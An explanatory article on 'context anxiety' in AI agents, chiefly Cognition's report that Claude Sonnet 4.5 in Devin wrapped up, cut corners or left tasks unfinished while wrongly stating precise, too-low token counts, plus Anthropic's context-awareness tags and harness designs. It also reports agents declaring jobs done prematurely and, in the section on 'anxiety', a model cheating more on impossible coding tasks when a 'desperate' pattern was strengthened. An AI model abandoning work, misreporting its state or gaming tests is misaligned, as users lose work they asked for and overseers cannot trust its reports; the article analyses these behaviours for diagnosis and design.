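# "Context anxiety" in AI agents: stopping early, and the token counts given to models

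## How an agent's context window fills, and what the model can know about it

In the middle of long jobs, AI agents sometimes hurry, summarise their work or stop, and write that they are running out of room in their context window when plenty remains. This behaviour is called "context anxiety". Cognition saw it in 2025 when it rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to fischerafael's *The model that learned to worry*, the model gave a precise figure for the space left, but it was too low.

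### Tokens, windows and the software around the model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a short word or a piece of one. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token is about 3.5 English characters for Claude models. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can hold in one request, including both what it reads and what it writes. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) puts *The Great Gatsby* at about 64,000 tokens, so the standard 200,000-token window that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had could hold three copies of the novel. Most current Claude models have a window of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*.

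A separate output limit caps how many tokens the model can write in a single response. The developer sets it with the max_tokens parameter, up to 128,000 on Claude models with a million-token context window. A response can reach this limit while most of the window is still empty.

On its own, a model only turns one sequence of tokens into another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a function with no persistent state and no awareness of time. What makes an agent out of it is the harness, the software that runs the model's tools, keeps the history and assembles the prompt for each call. Since the model retains nothing between calls, the harness sends the conversation again every time, with the newest tool result at the end. The guide writes the constraint on each call as

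C ≥ S + M + T + H + R

where C is the window, S the system prompt (standing instructions), M any material the harness fetches from memory, T the tool definitions, H the history and R the space it reserves for the response. C stays fixed while H grows.

### One session, step by step

In this example, which uses made-up round numbers, an agent has a context window of 200,000 tokens and an output limit of 20,000, and a user asks it to find out why a web shop charges some customers twice.

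| Step | The model writes | The tool returns | Total in context | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: instructions, tool definitions, request (16,000) | – | – | 16,000 | 184,000 |
| 1. Read the payment code | 1,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 153,000 |
| 2. Read the tests and their data | 2,000 | 45,000 | 94,000 | 106,000 |
| 3. Edit the code | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 4. Run all the tests | 1,000 | 59,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 |
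| 5. Read the server log | 2,000 | 30,000 | 192,000 | 8,000 |

After five steps, the model has written 11,000 of the 192,000 tokens. Tool results make up 165,000, and the model could not be sure how long each result would be before calling the tool. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar session in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model reads a file, patches a bug and runs the tests, and the test output pushes the session over its threshold. Real jobs can be far longer. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem for one open model on a set of software tasks.

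Suppose the server log had run to 45,000 tokens. The next request would then carry 207,000 tokens of input, and Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs call the model, would reject it with the error "prompt is too long". At 192,000 tokens, the input fits, but a full 20,000-token response does not. For Claude 4.5 and later models, the API accepts such a request and cuts the response off if it fills the window, here after 8,000 tokens. For earlier models, it returns an error by default. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, Claude Code responds to this kind of rejection by retrying with a smaller output limit, and if no reduction can fit, it shortens the history.

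Each response includes a label for why it ended, and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists these labels. One means the context window is full, another means the response reached the output limit, and a third, end_turn, means the model finished by itself. An agent that quits because it thinks the window is nearly full would normally return end_turn, just as it would after completing the job. A developer can tell from this label that no token limit cut the agent off, but not why the agent stopped.

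Most harnesses free up space before the window is full. In compaction, the harness replaces earlier history with a summary, usually written by the model itself. Tirmazi and colleagues give 95 percent of the window as a typical trigger, which the imaginary session crosses at step 5. With a summary of 8,000 tokens, the context would shrink to 24,000 tokens, leaving 176,000 free. In a context reset, the agent starts with an empty context and a written handover from the previous session. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes Claude playing Pokémon, reading its own notes after a reset and continuing hours of training. Usage of the terms varies, and Belcak and colleagues use "compaction" for opening a new conversation with the original task and the summary, which is close to a reset.

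A summary can lose details that the agent later needs. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that tosses a coin repeatedly and must later report the result of one particular toss. A summary of fixed size will eventually lose that result, unless the harness also keeps a full record that the agent can search. On ordinary work, the damage was small in their tests. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks and capped the context at sizes between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens, which forced frequent compaction. Compared with runs that kept the whole history, scores changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, and between −3.3 and +4.4 for GPT 5.6 Sol. So in a harness that compacts well, even an agent that knew its window was nearly full would rarely have a reason to abandon the task.

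### Why the model has no gauge

Unless it is told, a model cannot determine its context limit, because the limit depends on how the model is deployed. The architecture sets a maximum, and Tirmazi and colleagues define the context window as this hard bound. Whoever serves the model can enforce a lower limit, which Belcak and colleagues allow for in their definition of window size. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, from autumn 2025, lists three sizes for Claude Sonnet 4.5: 200,000 tokens as standard, 500,000 for enterprise customers of Claude.ai, and a million for eligible organisations that switched on a test feature. A 160,000-token conversation with no message about limits would give the model identical text in all three cases, but the space left would be 40,000, 340,000 or 840,000 tokens.

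That leaves three ways for a model to get a figure for how many tokens it has left. Somebody can tell it. Anthropic does this for some Claude models with a running count in the prompt, and has compared a model without a count to a contestant in a cooking show without a clock. The model can also infer the figure from the length and content of the text, but *Context Language Models* (2026) reports that models estimate the length of a long context poorly. Even a model that knew it had used exactly 160,000 tokens would also need to know the size of the window to work out how many remained. Or the model can rely on its training, which might have taught it to assume a usual window size or to finish at a certain length. Either would mislead it wherever the deployment differs from what it met in training.

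### Four quantities that can come apart

Four quantities are easily confused when discussing "the space left". The *actual remainder* is the number of tokens left before the limit the system enforces. The *stated remainder* is the number given in the model's prompt, which may be wrong. The *believed remainder* is the space the model writes that it has, or acts as if it has; "belief" here refers only to that output and behavior. *Required tokens* are the number needed to finish the task.

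In a variation on the earlier session, the developer has just switched on the million-token window at step 4, when the context holds 160,000 tokens. That leaves 840,000, and finishing the job would take 60,000. But the harness still has the old setting and writes into the prompt that 40,000 tokens remain. The model writes that it has about 15,000 left and had better wrap up.

If the agent stops here, that is context anxiety, because the 840,000 tokens left are far more than the 60,000 the job needs. A model that relied on the harness's figure of 40,000 would also have stopped, since that is too little for the job, and the fault would then lie with the harness. But the output gives a figure of 15,000, which nobody supplied, and this suggests that the model made its own estimate. Without that sentence in the output, an observer could not tell which of the two caused the early stop.

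If the window had really been 200,000 tokens, with no compaction available, stopping at step 4 to write a handover would have been good judgement. A model with an accurate count of 840,000 tokens could still quit if it wrongly estimated that the job needed two million. Correcting the token count would not fix that error, because the model would have misjudged the size of the task.

### Poor late work has other causes

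Agents also do worse late in a session for reasons unrelated to their estimate of the remaining space. The best known is context rot, a loss of accuracy as the text in the window grows. Hong, Troynikov and Huber measured it in 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, in *Context Rot* (2025). In one test, they hid a sentence in unrelated text and asked a question that the sentence answers. They used 11 positions for the sentence and 8 lengths of text. The question stayed equally hard, but the models became less reliable as the text grew. Anthropic attributes this to the usual model design, which relates every token to every other, making n² pairs for n tokens. In the imaginary session, the context grows tenfold between the start and step 4, so the number of pairs grows a hundredfold. Anthropic describes the loss of accuracy as gradual rather than sudden.

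A long context also doesn't always hurt on balance. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with a 200,000-token window and a million-token window on 42 long tasks. With the larger window, the model scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Length may not be the main cause of some failures. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested mostly small or older models and found that success fell as the number of dependent steps rose, and fell faster when the context was kept short.

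Context rot is usually measured by wrong answers. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a different symptom, early stopping, in a pattern that complicates any quick diagnosis of context anxiety. The study gave four open models hard research questions and context windows of roughly 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. The models often gave up, or handed in a wrong answer while admitting doubt, long before the window was full. On one benchmark, 58.2 percent of GLM-4.7's runs ended this way, and 57.8 percent still did when the model was told to keep searching.

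Xia and colleagues then had another model label whether each step of a run was a struggle, meaning repeated failure or no progress. Among GLM-4.7's runs of similar length, those with more struggle generally ended in surrender more often. Runs of similar length have about the same room left, so an accumulation of failed searches explains the difference more readily than a shortage of space, real or imagined. But at the same level of struggle, longer runs also generally ended in surrender more often.

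When the harness compacted the history by summarising it at 32,000 tokens, GLM-4.7's rate of giving up or answering in doubt on that benchmark dropped to 1.4 percent and its accuracy rose from 33.8 to 49 percent, although 41.6 percent of runs ended with no answer. This is weaker evidence about the cause than the comparison at equal lengths, because a summary removes the record of failure but also shortens the text. The rate would therefore also fall if the model were estimating its remaining space from the text's length.

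Sloppy or abbreviated work near the end of a session is therefore not enough to establish context anxiety. The evidence would be better if the agent gave a shortage of space as its reason, and better still if its behaviour changed when someone altered only the token count.

### The word "anxiety"

The term "context anxiety" describes behaviour and leaves open whether the model feels anything. Researchers at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about 171 emotion words and extracted the pattern of internal activity that went with each (*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, 2026). Deep in one coding session, the pattern for "desperate" became active as the model noted how fast it was using its token budget. When the researchers strengthened that pattern, the model cheated more often on impossible programming tasks. This is evidence that the pattern can influence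 behaviour, though cheating is not the same as stopping early. The researchers add that none of their findings show whether a language model feels anything.

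## The running token count in Claude's prompts

A model cannot work out its own context limit, so the surest way to tell it the limit is to write the number into the prompt. Anthropic began doing this in autumn 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller, faster Claude Haiku 4.5, and calls the feature context awareness. One short piece of text gives the size of the context window, and another, added after every tool call, gives the number of tokens used and left.

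### The two tags

Anthropic's documentation from October 2025 shows both in their exact form. At the start of a conversation, the model receives the total:

```
<budget:token_budget>200000</budget:token_budget>
```

The number matches the window of the product, so it can also be 500,000 or a million. After each tool call, the model receives an update:

```
<system_warning>Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining</system_warning>
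```

In this example, the conversation has used 35,000 tokens, or 17.5 percent of the window, and 165,000 are left. A version of the page that Anthropic had online in June 2026 shows the same usage with a total of one million tokens, which leaves 965,000.

The tag names are a little misleading. The "budget" is the size of the context window, not an allowance for the task, and the "warning" appears after every tool call, including the first, when nearly all of the window is still free.

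According to Anthropic, the API injects these tags automatically and puts the total into the system prompt of every request. A log of what the harness sent would therefore not show them. To find the count the model was given at some point, a developer must reconstruct it from the usage figures returned with each response.

The model's thinking (the reasoning it writes before an answer) takes up space in the window. Images do too, and the figures in the tags include them. The number of tokens used can also fall, because on Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 the API removes thinking from earlier turns when the user next writes.

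### What the count leaves out

The token count doesn't update between tool calls, so the latest figure in the prompt becomes outdated as the model writes. This usually matters little because agents write little per step. In the previous section's web-shop session, the agent never wrote more than 5,000 tokens in a step. But it can matter a lot in a long answer. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude 4.5* gives an example of a response that reached the end of the window, with 150,000 tokens of input and 49,950 of output. If a tool call had come just before that response, the update would have shown 50,000 tokens remaining, and the model would have used almost all of them without another update. In a conversation with no tool calls, the model gets the total and no updates.

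Sonnet 4.5 also tends to make several tool calls at once, according to Anthropic's prompting guide for the Claude 4 models. If it requests three files together and each turns out to be 30,000 tokens long, the token count can't reflect the first file until after the model has requested the other two.

The larger omission is the size of the task. The tag shows 165,000 tokens remaining whether the job needs another 60,000 or another 400,000, so the model has to estimate the requirement itself. Anthropic compares a model without a count to a cooking show contestant without a clock, but even a contestant with a clock has to estimate how long the roast will take. A studio clock also keeps running while the contestant works, unlike the token count.

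### What the training was meant to teach

Anthropic added the tags to the prompt and also trained the models to use the count to keep working until the end of a task, instead of guessing how many tokens remain.

The fullest account is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5, a report on the model's training and safety tests. As models became more capable, they reached the end of the context window more often while attempting agentic tasks during reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model is rewarded for good results. Anthropic therefore gave Haiku 4.5 precise information during training about how much of the window it had used. This was meant to teach the model when and how to wrap up as the limit approached, and to reason more persistently when the limit was far away.

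The system card doesn't explain why a count should help with persistence. One plausible reason is that an attempt that reaches the end of the context window without an answer presumably earns little or no reward. A model that can't tell how much room is left may do best by always finishing early, even on tasks where it has plenty. With a count, it needs to hurry only when it is running out of room.

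If the training worked as described, it also taught the model to finish when the count of remaining tokens is low, so a model that wraps up after receiving a falsely low count is doing what it learned to do.

It is much less clear how well the training worked. Anthropic reports that the intervention, "along with others", was effective at limiting "laziness", meaning that a model stops too soon, gives incomplete answers or cuts corners. It gives no figures, and readers can't separate the effect of the count from that of the other measures. The claim covers only Haiku 4.5. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic writes that context awareness "helps prevent premature task abandonment", but again reports no test.

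Published with the launch of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that context editing, which clears old tool results out of the window, improved performance on an internal set of search tasks by 29 percent. The gain was 39 percent when context editing was combined with a memory tool that lets the model keep files outside the window. In a web search test of 100 turns, context editing cut token use by 84 percent. None of these figures shows the effect of the tags, because none compares a model that has the count with the same model without it. The documentation is therefore good evidence that the signal exists, but almost no evidence that the models use it well.

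Anthropic's prompting guide warns that, near the limit, Claude "may sometimes naturally try to wrap up work". The system card describes this behavior as the aim for Haiku 4.5, so it is a malfunction only when the limit in the tag is not the actual limit on the work.

### When the number is misleading

The total in the tag is the size of the window and does not account for what the harness will do as the window fills. The prompting guide therefore advises developers whose harness compacts the history, or lets the model save its work to files, to explain this in the prompt. The guide's sample text includes a notice that compaction will happen automatically, the instruction "do not stop tasks early due to token budget concerns", and a request to save progress before the window refreshes.

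Harnesses commonly compact the conversation before the window is full. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, does so by default at 90 percent of the window when automatic compaction is used, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. It can also warn the model to save material first, which the tags do not do. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* gives the same threshold for Docker Agent, a tool for building and running agents, and uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its example. With a 200,000-token window, the threshold is 180,000 tokens, when the tag still shows 20,000 remaining. Docker Agent relies on its own estimate of token use, so it may not compact at exactly 180,000 tokens by the API's count.

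The table below shows how far off the tag is under different made-up settings at step 4 of the web-shop session, when the context holds 160,000 tokens. The compaction figures are based on an assumed 8,000-token summary plus the 16,000 tokens for instructions, tool definitions and the request.

| What the harness does | Remaining, by the tag | What is really left |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the window fill up | 40,000 | 40,000 |
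| Ends the run at 170,000 tokens to save money | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Compacts at 180,000 tokens | 40,000 | 20,000 before the summary, then 156,000 before the next one |
| Clears the tool results of steps 1 and 2 | 40,000 before clearing | 115,000 after clearing |
| Switches on the million-token window but caps its use at 200,000 | 840,000 | 40,000 |

With compaction, the count overstates by 20,000 how many tokens remain before the next summary, so a model that plans to save its notes at the last moment could lose them. It also greatly understates the room left for the whole job, because work can continue after each summary. An agent that quits here because only 40,000 tokens remain has read the tag correctly but has no good reason to stop. This would count as context anxiety as this article uses the term, but the cause would be a prompt that doesn't explain that the harness compacts the context,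 rather than a bad estimate by the model.

Clearing old tool results has a similar effect. The figure of 40,000 is right when the model reads it, but the tag doesn't show that clearing will soon free another 75,000 tokens. The tag's figure is far too high only in the last row, an arrangement that Cognition deliberately used to work around early stopping.

A harness can also put its own count in the prompt alongside the API's, and that count can be wrong. With prompt caching, a discount for text that the API has recently processed, Anthropic splits the input count across three fields, and all three count towards the window. If 150,000 of the 160,000 tokens at step 4 came from the cache, the input_tokens field would contain at most 10,000. A harness that subtracted only that field from the 200,000-token window would write into the prompt that at least 190,000 tokens remained, while the API's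 tag would show 40,000. The model would see both figures, but someone reading only the harness's log would see only the wrong one.

In chat products, a conversation may be able to continue after the window fills. Anthropic notes that interfaces such as Claude.ai can drop the oldest text as new text comes in. The total may also differ in these products. Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, an unofficial comparison posted by a user in 2026, includes an opening tag with 190,000, which matches none of the totals in the documentation. If the comparison is genuine, Anthropic set a separate total for Claude.ai. That would be a sensible way to keep the tag accurate in any product that reserves part of the window.

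### When the tags went live

Sonnet 4.5 launched with context awareness on 29 September 2025. Anthropic's post on context management from that day describes the model's "built-in context awareness", which tracks the available tokens throughout a conversation, but does not show the tags. The main announcement, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, mentions neither the feature nor the tags. The documentation included the exact wording by late October, after Haiku 4.5 had come out.

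API requests therefore probably carried a count from the first day, though the launch posts don't prove that it already had the documented form. The evidence doesn't establish a start date for the other products. The 500,000 total for enterprise customers implies that Claude.ai had the tags by October. The evidence for Claude Code is weaker. Axivo's *The Warning That Wasn't a Warning* (2026), a blog entry that Claude wrote for a user, quotes an update from Claude Code with 140,882 of 200,000 tokens used and 59,118 remaining. The format matches the documentation, and the used and remaining tokens add up to the total. Claude Code compacts its history automatically, so the tag would count down to a limit the session might never reach.

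Anthropic's pages also differ on which models had the feature. In December 2025, Anthropic listed Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The page that documents the tags listed only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. Anthropic later added newer Sonnet models to that page and then removed them, so as of November 2026 it again lists only those two. That page is probably the better guide, because it describes what the API sends.

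Cognition's report came out in the same month as the launch, so Devin's requests may or may not have included the tags. If they did, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it had less room than it did even with a count from the API in its prompt. Otherwise, the model had no such count to go on, and adding one might have helped.

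## Cognition's report on Devin and Claude Sonnet 4.5

Cognition published its findings in a blog post, "Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5: Lessons and Challenges", on 29 September 2025, the day the model came out. Devin plans a software job, writes the code, runs the tests and tries again, in sessions that can last for hours, so it fills context windows that a chatbot rarely would. Cognition could also compare the model with earlier ones, because its research team has run nearly every generation of Claude, according to Anthropic's 2026 customer story *Working at the frontier*.

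A shorter companion post, *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025), reports that the new model brought gains of 18 percent in planning and 12 percent in Cognition's end-to-end tests, the largest since Claude Sonnet 3.6. But Cognition couldn't simply swap the model in, because it behaved in ways that Devin's design didn't allow for, several of them related to the context window.

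### What Cognition saw

As its context window filled up, Sonnet 4.5 started summarising its progress unprompted and became quicker to settle on a fix and close the task. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Is A Very Good Model* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes Cognition's account, which adds that Cognition had never noticed these behaviours in earlier models. Wrapping up would be good judgement if the window really was nearly full, and Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 to do so in that situation.

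Kellogg (2025) responded to Cognition's post the same day in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, guessing that Anthropic had trained the model to work the way Claude Code does. Claude Code compacts the history as the context window fills, so a model trained in it might learn to summarise at that point. Some of that effort would be wasted in Devin, which has its own memory systems. Kellogg offered no evidence beyond Cognition's post, but the guess is plausible. Anthropic's prompting guide says Sonnet 4.5 is particularly good at saving the state of a job and continuing in a fresh window.

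Unfinished work was a more serious problem. Nolan (2025) reports in the Fortune article *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Cognition's researchers saw the model cut corners or leave tasks incomplete when it believed space was running out, even with ample context left. This is the observation that fits the definition of context anxiety. Cognition did not publish how often this happened, and "ample" could mean 20,000 tokens or 120,000. The difference matters because 20,000 tokens would not have covered step 4 of the web-shop session described earlier, where a single test run returned 59,000.

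Cognition also reported that the model "consistently underestimates how many tokens it has left" and that these wrong estimates were very precise. Nolan gives no example, but a hypothetical one would be a model that writes "23,400 tokens remaining" when 50,000 remain. Someone reading that figure in a log could easily mistake it for a measured count, though it is less than half the true number.

Finally, Sonnet 4.5 wrote notes to itself in files, more noticeably near the end of the window. Cognition tried directing Devin to work from these notes, which were useful in some cases but less effective than Devin's existing memory systems. In *Proactive Agent State Externalization*, an entry based on Cognition's post in a catalogue of agent designs, Balic gives CHANGELOG.md and SUMMARY.md as typical file names and warns that a model may spend more tokens on documentation than on the problem.

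Note-taking is weak evidence that the model perceives a shortage of space. Anthropic's guide encourages it, suggesting a progress.txt and a tests.json for long jobs. The model also takes notes on small tasks. In *Agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 is creating a lot of unnecessary .md*, Rubanskyi (2025) complained that Atlassian's coding agent sometimes produced two or three new files of 60 lines or more for code changes of about 20 lines. Changes that small come nowhere near filling a context window, and Rubanskyi suspected that the agent's system prompt was the cause. The increase in note-taking near the end of the window is stronger evidence, but an agent also has more to write down late in a session.

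The first reports from outside Devin were impressions. One user quoted by Mowshowitz compared the model to a therapist clumsily trying to tidy up messy emotions in the last five minutes of a session. The user blamed context awareness combined with mental-health safety training, and so didn't attribute the behavior to context awareness alone.

### How the meaning of the name shifted

Cognition used "context anxiety" to describe the model's reaction to a perceived shortage of context space. Nolan's article introduced the phrase to business readers a week later. Researchers have since used it for at least two other things.

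*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) calls "context anxiety" an informal term and defines it as a model worrying that it can't solve a task within its token limits when it has enough tokens to do so. This is close to Cognition's use, but the paper attributes the worry to a bad estimate of how many tokens the task requires, while Cognition described a bad estimate of how many tokens remain. An accurate count of the remaining tokens would correct only the second error.

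*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) uses "context anxiety" for models that compact their history more aggressively than they need to. Without an instruction to wait, Anthropic's Opus model typically first compacted its history after about 20,000 tokens, or 16 percent of a 128,000-token budget. The paper cites Igbinedion and colleagues for the term and describes their work as being about models that misjudge their remaining budget, although they measured estimates of how many tokens a solution takes.

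An agent that compacts early still carries on with the job. One reason given in the paper for early compaction is that the agent may have learned in training to keep its context short, which requires no mistaken belief about the limit. A high rate of early compaction therefore does not confirm what Cognition saw in Devin.

### The million-token workaround

Cognition found what it called an unexpected trick, which was to switch on Anthropic's beta million-token window but limit Devin to 200,000 tokens. Cognition reported that the model then "thinks it has plenty of runway" and behaves normally, without the shortcuts or the loss of performance. Not every developer could have done the same. Anthropic had launched the beta with the earlier Sonnet 4, at first only for API customers with Tier 4 or custom rate limits.

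The table compares the two set-ups at a point where the session has used 150,000 tokens.

| At 150,000 tokens used | Standard window | Million-token window, capped at 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens really left | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Declared size of the window | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tokens left, by a count based on the declared size | 50,000 | 850,000 |
| Share of the declared window used | 75% | 15% |

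The two counts differ by 800,000 tokens throughout the session. When Devin reaches the cap, a count based on the declared size would still show 800,000 tokens left and a window only one-fifth full. A model might have learned to wrap up when 20,000 tokens remain, or when it has used 90 percent of the window, but it would never reach either point under the cap.

Suppose Devin is at the same step of the same job in both set-ups. The text is equally long, so any context rot should be equally bad, and a habit of finishing after a certain number of tokens should take effect at the same point. Devin actually has 50,000 tokens left in both, and only the declared limit differs. If Devin stops hurrying when that limit is raised, the hurrying probably depended on the declared limit, since neither the length of the text nor the number of tokens actually left can explain the change.

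The workaround replaces the low token count given to the model, while Anthropic's suggested instruction leaves that count in place and asks the model not to stop early.

The workaround also removes a useful warning. When Devin is 10,000 tokens from the cap, the model still appears to have 810,000 left and has no reason to save its notes, so Devin has to step in. Cognition wrote that planning a token budget now meant knowing when the model would summarise on its own and when Devin had to intervene.

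### Why the recovery is only suggestive

Cognition published no trial counts and no controlled comparison of the two windows. Marcu says the testing took place "over the past few days". The gains of 18 and 12 percent reflect the new model as a whole, and nobody measured how much the workaround contributed to them.

Without session counts, chance is hard to rule out. Suppose, for illustration, that Sonnet 4.5 stopped early in one session out of ten. Even if the workaround did nothing, ten sessions would then pass without an early stop about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). It would take 29 clean sessions to bring that below 5 percent. Cognition may well have run far more, since it had good reason to test the model thoroughly before releasing it to customers. But "behaves normally" is also a judgement, and the team that applied the fix may be inclined to think it worked.

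The switch may also have changed more than the declared limit. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reports that the model scored 78.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in a million-token configuration and 77.2 percent with 200,000 tokens. That one-point gap is too small to explain what Cognition saw, but the two are separate configurations of the product, and outsiders can't tell whether they differ only in window size.

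A larger window also makes some accidental overruns harmless. If Sonnet 4.5 reads three 30,000-token files at once when the context holds 150,000 tokens, the next request will contain 240,000, which is too long for the standard window but fits easily in the larger one. A harness that checked its cap only between requests could then shorten the history afterwards. Some of the "degraded performance" could have gone away for this reason, even if the model's estimate of its remaining space had stayed the same.

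A developer turns on the larger context window with a setting sent alongside the request, outside the text the model receives. Sonnet 4.5 therefore had access to the new total only if its prompt included it, either in the API's own tags or in a line that Devin added. Cognition didn't state which tags Devin's prompts contained, and this is the most important gap in its report. If the prompt didn't include the total, the declared limit could not have influenced the model, and the recovery must have had another cause.

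### Precise estimates that were too low

Anthropic launched Sonnet 4.5 with context awareness, and a model that receives an accurate token count after every tool call should not keep misjudging how many tokens it has left. The bad estimates therefore suggest that the model had no such count or didn't use it properly. But the workaround's success suggests that the model was reading a figure from its prompt, which must have contained at least the total if the workaround worked the way Cognition thought.

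Devin's prompts may have contained no token count during the tests. Cognition began testing before the public launch, and early access may not have included the tags. A model that was given exact token counts throughout its training might well produce exact figures when given none, just as language models invent page numbers for books. This would explain why the figures were precise, but not why the errors all went in one direction or how the workaround worked.

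The model may instead have received the total size of its context window but no updates on how much it had used. If a harness runs tools in its own way and pastes the results in as ordinary text, the API would register no tool calls and send no updates. Sonnet 4.5 would then have to estimate its own use, which models do poorly with long texts. If it estimated 180,000 tokens when it had used 150,000, then with a 200,000-token window it would calculate that 20,000 were left instead of 50,000, and might well stop. With a million-token window, the same error would give 820,000 instead of 850,000, and it would keep working. This would explain both the false precision and the success of the workaround, provided the model tends to overestimate its use. But there is no public evidence that Devin passed its tool results in this way.

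A model with a complete and correct count could still report fewer tokens than it has left. It might reserve room for a final answer, so that with 50,000 tokens left and 30,000 reserved, it reports 20,000. Training could encourage such caution, since running out in the middle of a task is probably worse than finishing a little early. The low figure might instead come after the decision to stop. If training had taught the model to wrap up once its window was filled to a certain level, it could have learned to give a shortage of tokens as the reason, whatever the count showed. Both explanations are compatible with the workaround, since a much larger declared window would keep the model away from the point where it starts to wrap up.

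The model's apparent underestimates could also come from an error in the figure Cognition compared them with. A harness that overlooks cached tokens, as in the previous section's example, would overstate the room left, making a model with the correct figure seem to underestimate it. Cognition has experience building agents, so such a basic mistake seems unlikely. Smaller discrepancies seem more plausible. For instance, if Devin estimated token counts with its own formula, its figures could consistently differ from the correct ones in the same direction.

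Selection could also account for part of the pattern. An agent that is about to wrap up is more likely to mention how much space it thinks it has left than one that thinks it has plenty and keeps working. Remarks collected from Devin's logs would therefore contain mostly low estimates of the remaining space, even if the model's errors went both ways. That would weaken the claim that the model "consistently" underestimates, though it wouldn't explain why a model given a token count made errors at all.

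Cognition's two findings fit better with the explanations in which the model had a token total, with or without updates, than with the one in which it had no figure. This is true only if the workaround worked for the reason Cognition gave, which is uncertain.

Cognition could narrow down the source of the error by comparing each token estimate the model wrote in Devin's logs with the usage the API returned at that point and with any count in the prompt. A gap that widened during the session would suggest that the model was adding up its own use badly. A constant gap of, say, 30,000 tokens would suggest instead that the model was keeping a reserve or had the wrong total. If the model's figures matched the API's, the error would be in Devin's bookkeeping.

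## What Anthropic and other agent builders reported afterwards

Anthropic's engineers, who were building agents that write whole web applications over many hours, also saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish early. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development*, published in March 2026, describes context anxiety as models wrapping up too soon near "what they believe is their context limit". *Scaling Managed Agents*, which Anthropic published a month later, describes Sonnet 4.5 as finishing early "as it sensed its context limit approaching". The second wording implies that the limit really was close, while the first allows for the model being wrong about it, as Cognition said Sonnet 4.5 was.

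Neither post establishes why the model stopped early, because neither gives the number of tokens left when it stopped, the model's own estimate of that number, or how often this happened. But Sonnet 4.5 launched with context awareness, so the model in Anthropic's harness probably had an accurate token count. If it did, it more likely reacted badly to a correct count than misjudged how many tokens remained.

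### Why compaction was not enough

Anthropic found context anxiety so strong in Sonnet 4.5 that compaction alone was not enough for the model to work well on long tasks. It explained that compaction "doesn't give the agent a clean slate", whereas a context reset does.

This is hard to explain by token counts alone. A summary and a handover of the same length leave the same amount of free space, so a model that responded only to that space, or to an accurate count of it, should behave the same way after either.

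The difference may be due to timing. If the harness compacts at 180,000 tokens and the model wraps up at 150,000, the session ends before compaction can help. A harness built around resets ends each session after one piece of work, often long before the window fills, and starts another if work remains, so stopping early does little harm.

The summary might also carry the problem past compaction. A model that is about to wrap up might write that space is short or that it should finish quickly, and then read this as its own plan afterwards. A list of unfinished features is less likely to have that effect. This is a guess, since Anthropic published no summary that shows it happening.

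Another possible explanation is that Sonnet 4.5 wrote poor summaries. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that the model scored 43 percent on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, regardless of its compaction budget. Anthropic cites this result in describing how Claude models have improved at choosing what to remember. A model that keeps the wrong details will do badly after compaction even if it never tries to stop early.

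In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* reported that compaction was also not enough for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Running in a loop with compaction, the agent could not build a production-quality web application from a one-line request such as "build a clone of claude.ai". Often it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, which is nearly the opposite of context anxiety. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the application existed and declare the job done. That looks like early stopping, but a new session has most of its context window free, so lack of space is a poor explanation.

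### How a reset works in practice

Anthropic's solution in November was to divide the job into many sessions and keep the project's state in files. The first session, which Anthropic calls the initializer agent, sets up the project without writing any features. It creates a script that starts the application, a progress log, a first saved version of the code in git (a tool that records changes), and a list of everything the application must do. For the claude.ai clone, the list had more than 200 features, all marked as failing. The list helps prevent both failures by giving each session a small task and showing new sessions how much work remains.

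Every later session follows the same routine, according to Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two members of Anthropic's Applied AI team:

1. The agent checks which folder it is in and reads the progress log.
2. It runs the start-up script and a quick test, so that it begins from a working application.
3. It picks one feature that still fails its tests.
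4. It builds the feature and tries it out in a browser.
5. If the feature works, the agent saves the code in git and marks the feature as passing.
6. If other features still fail, the harness starts a new session with an empty context.

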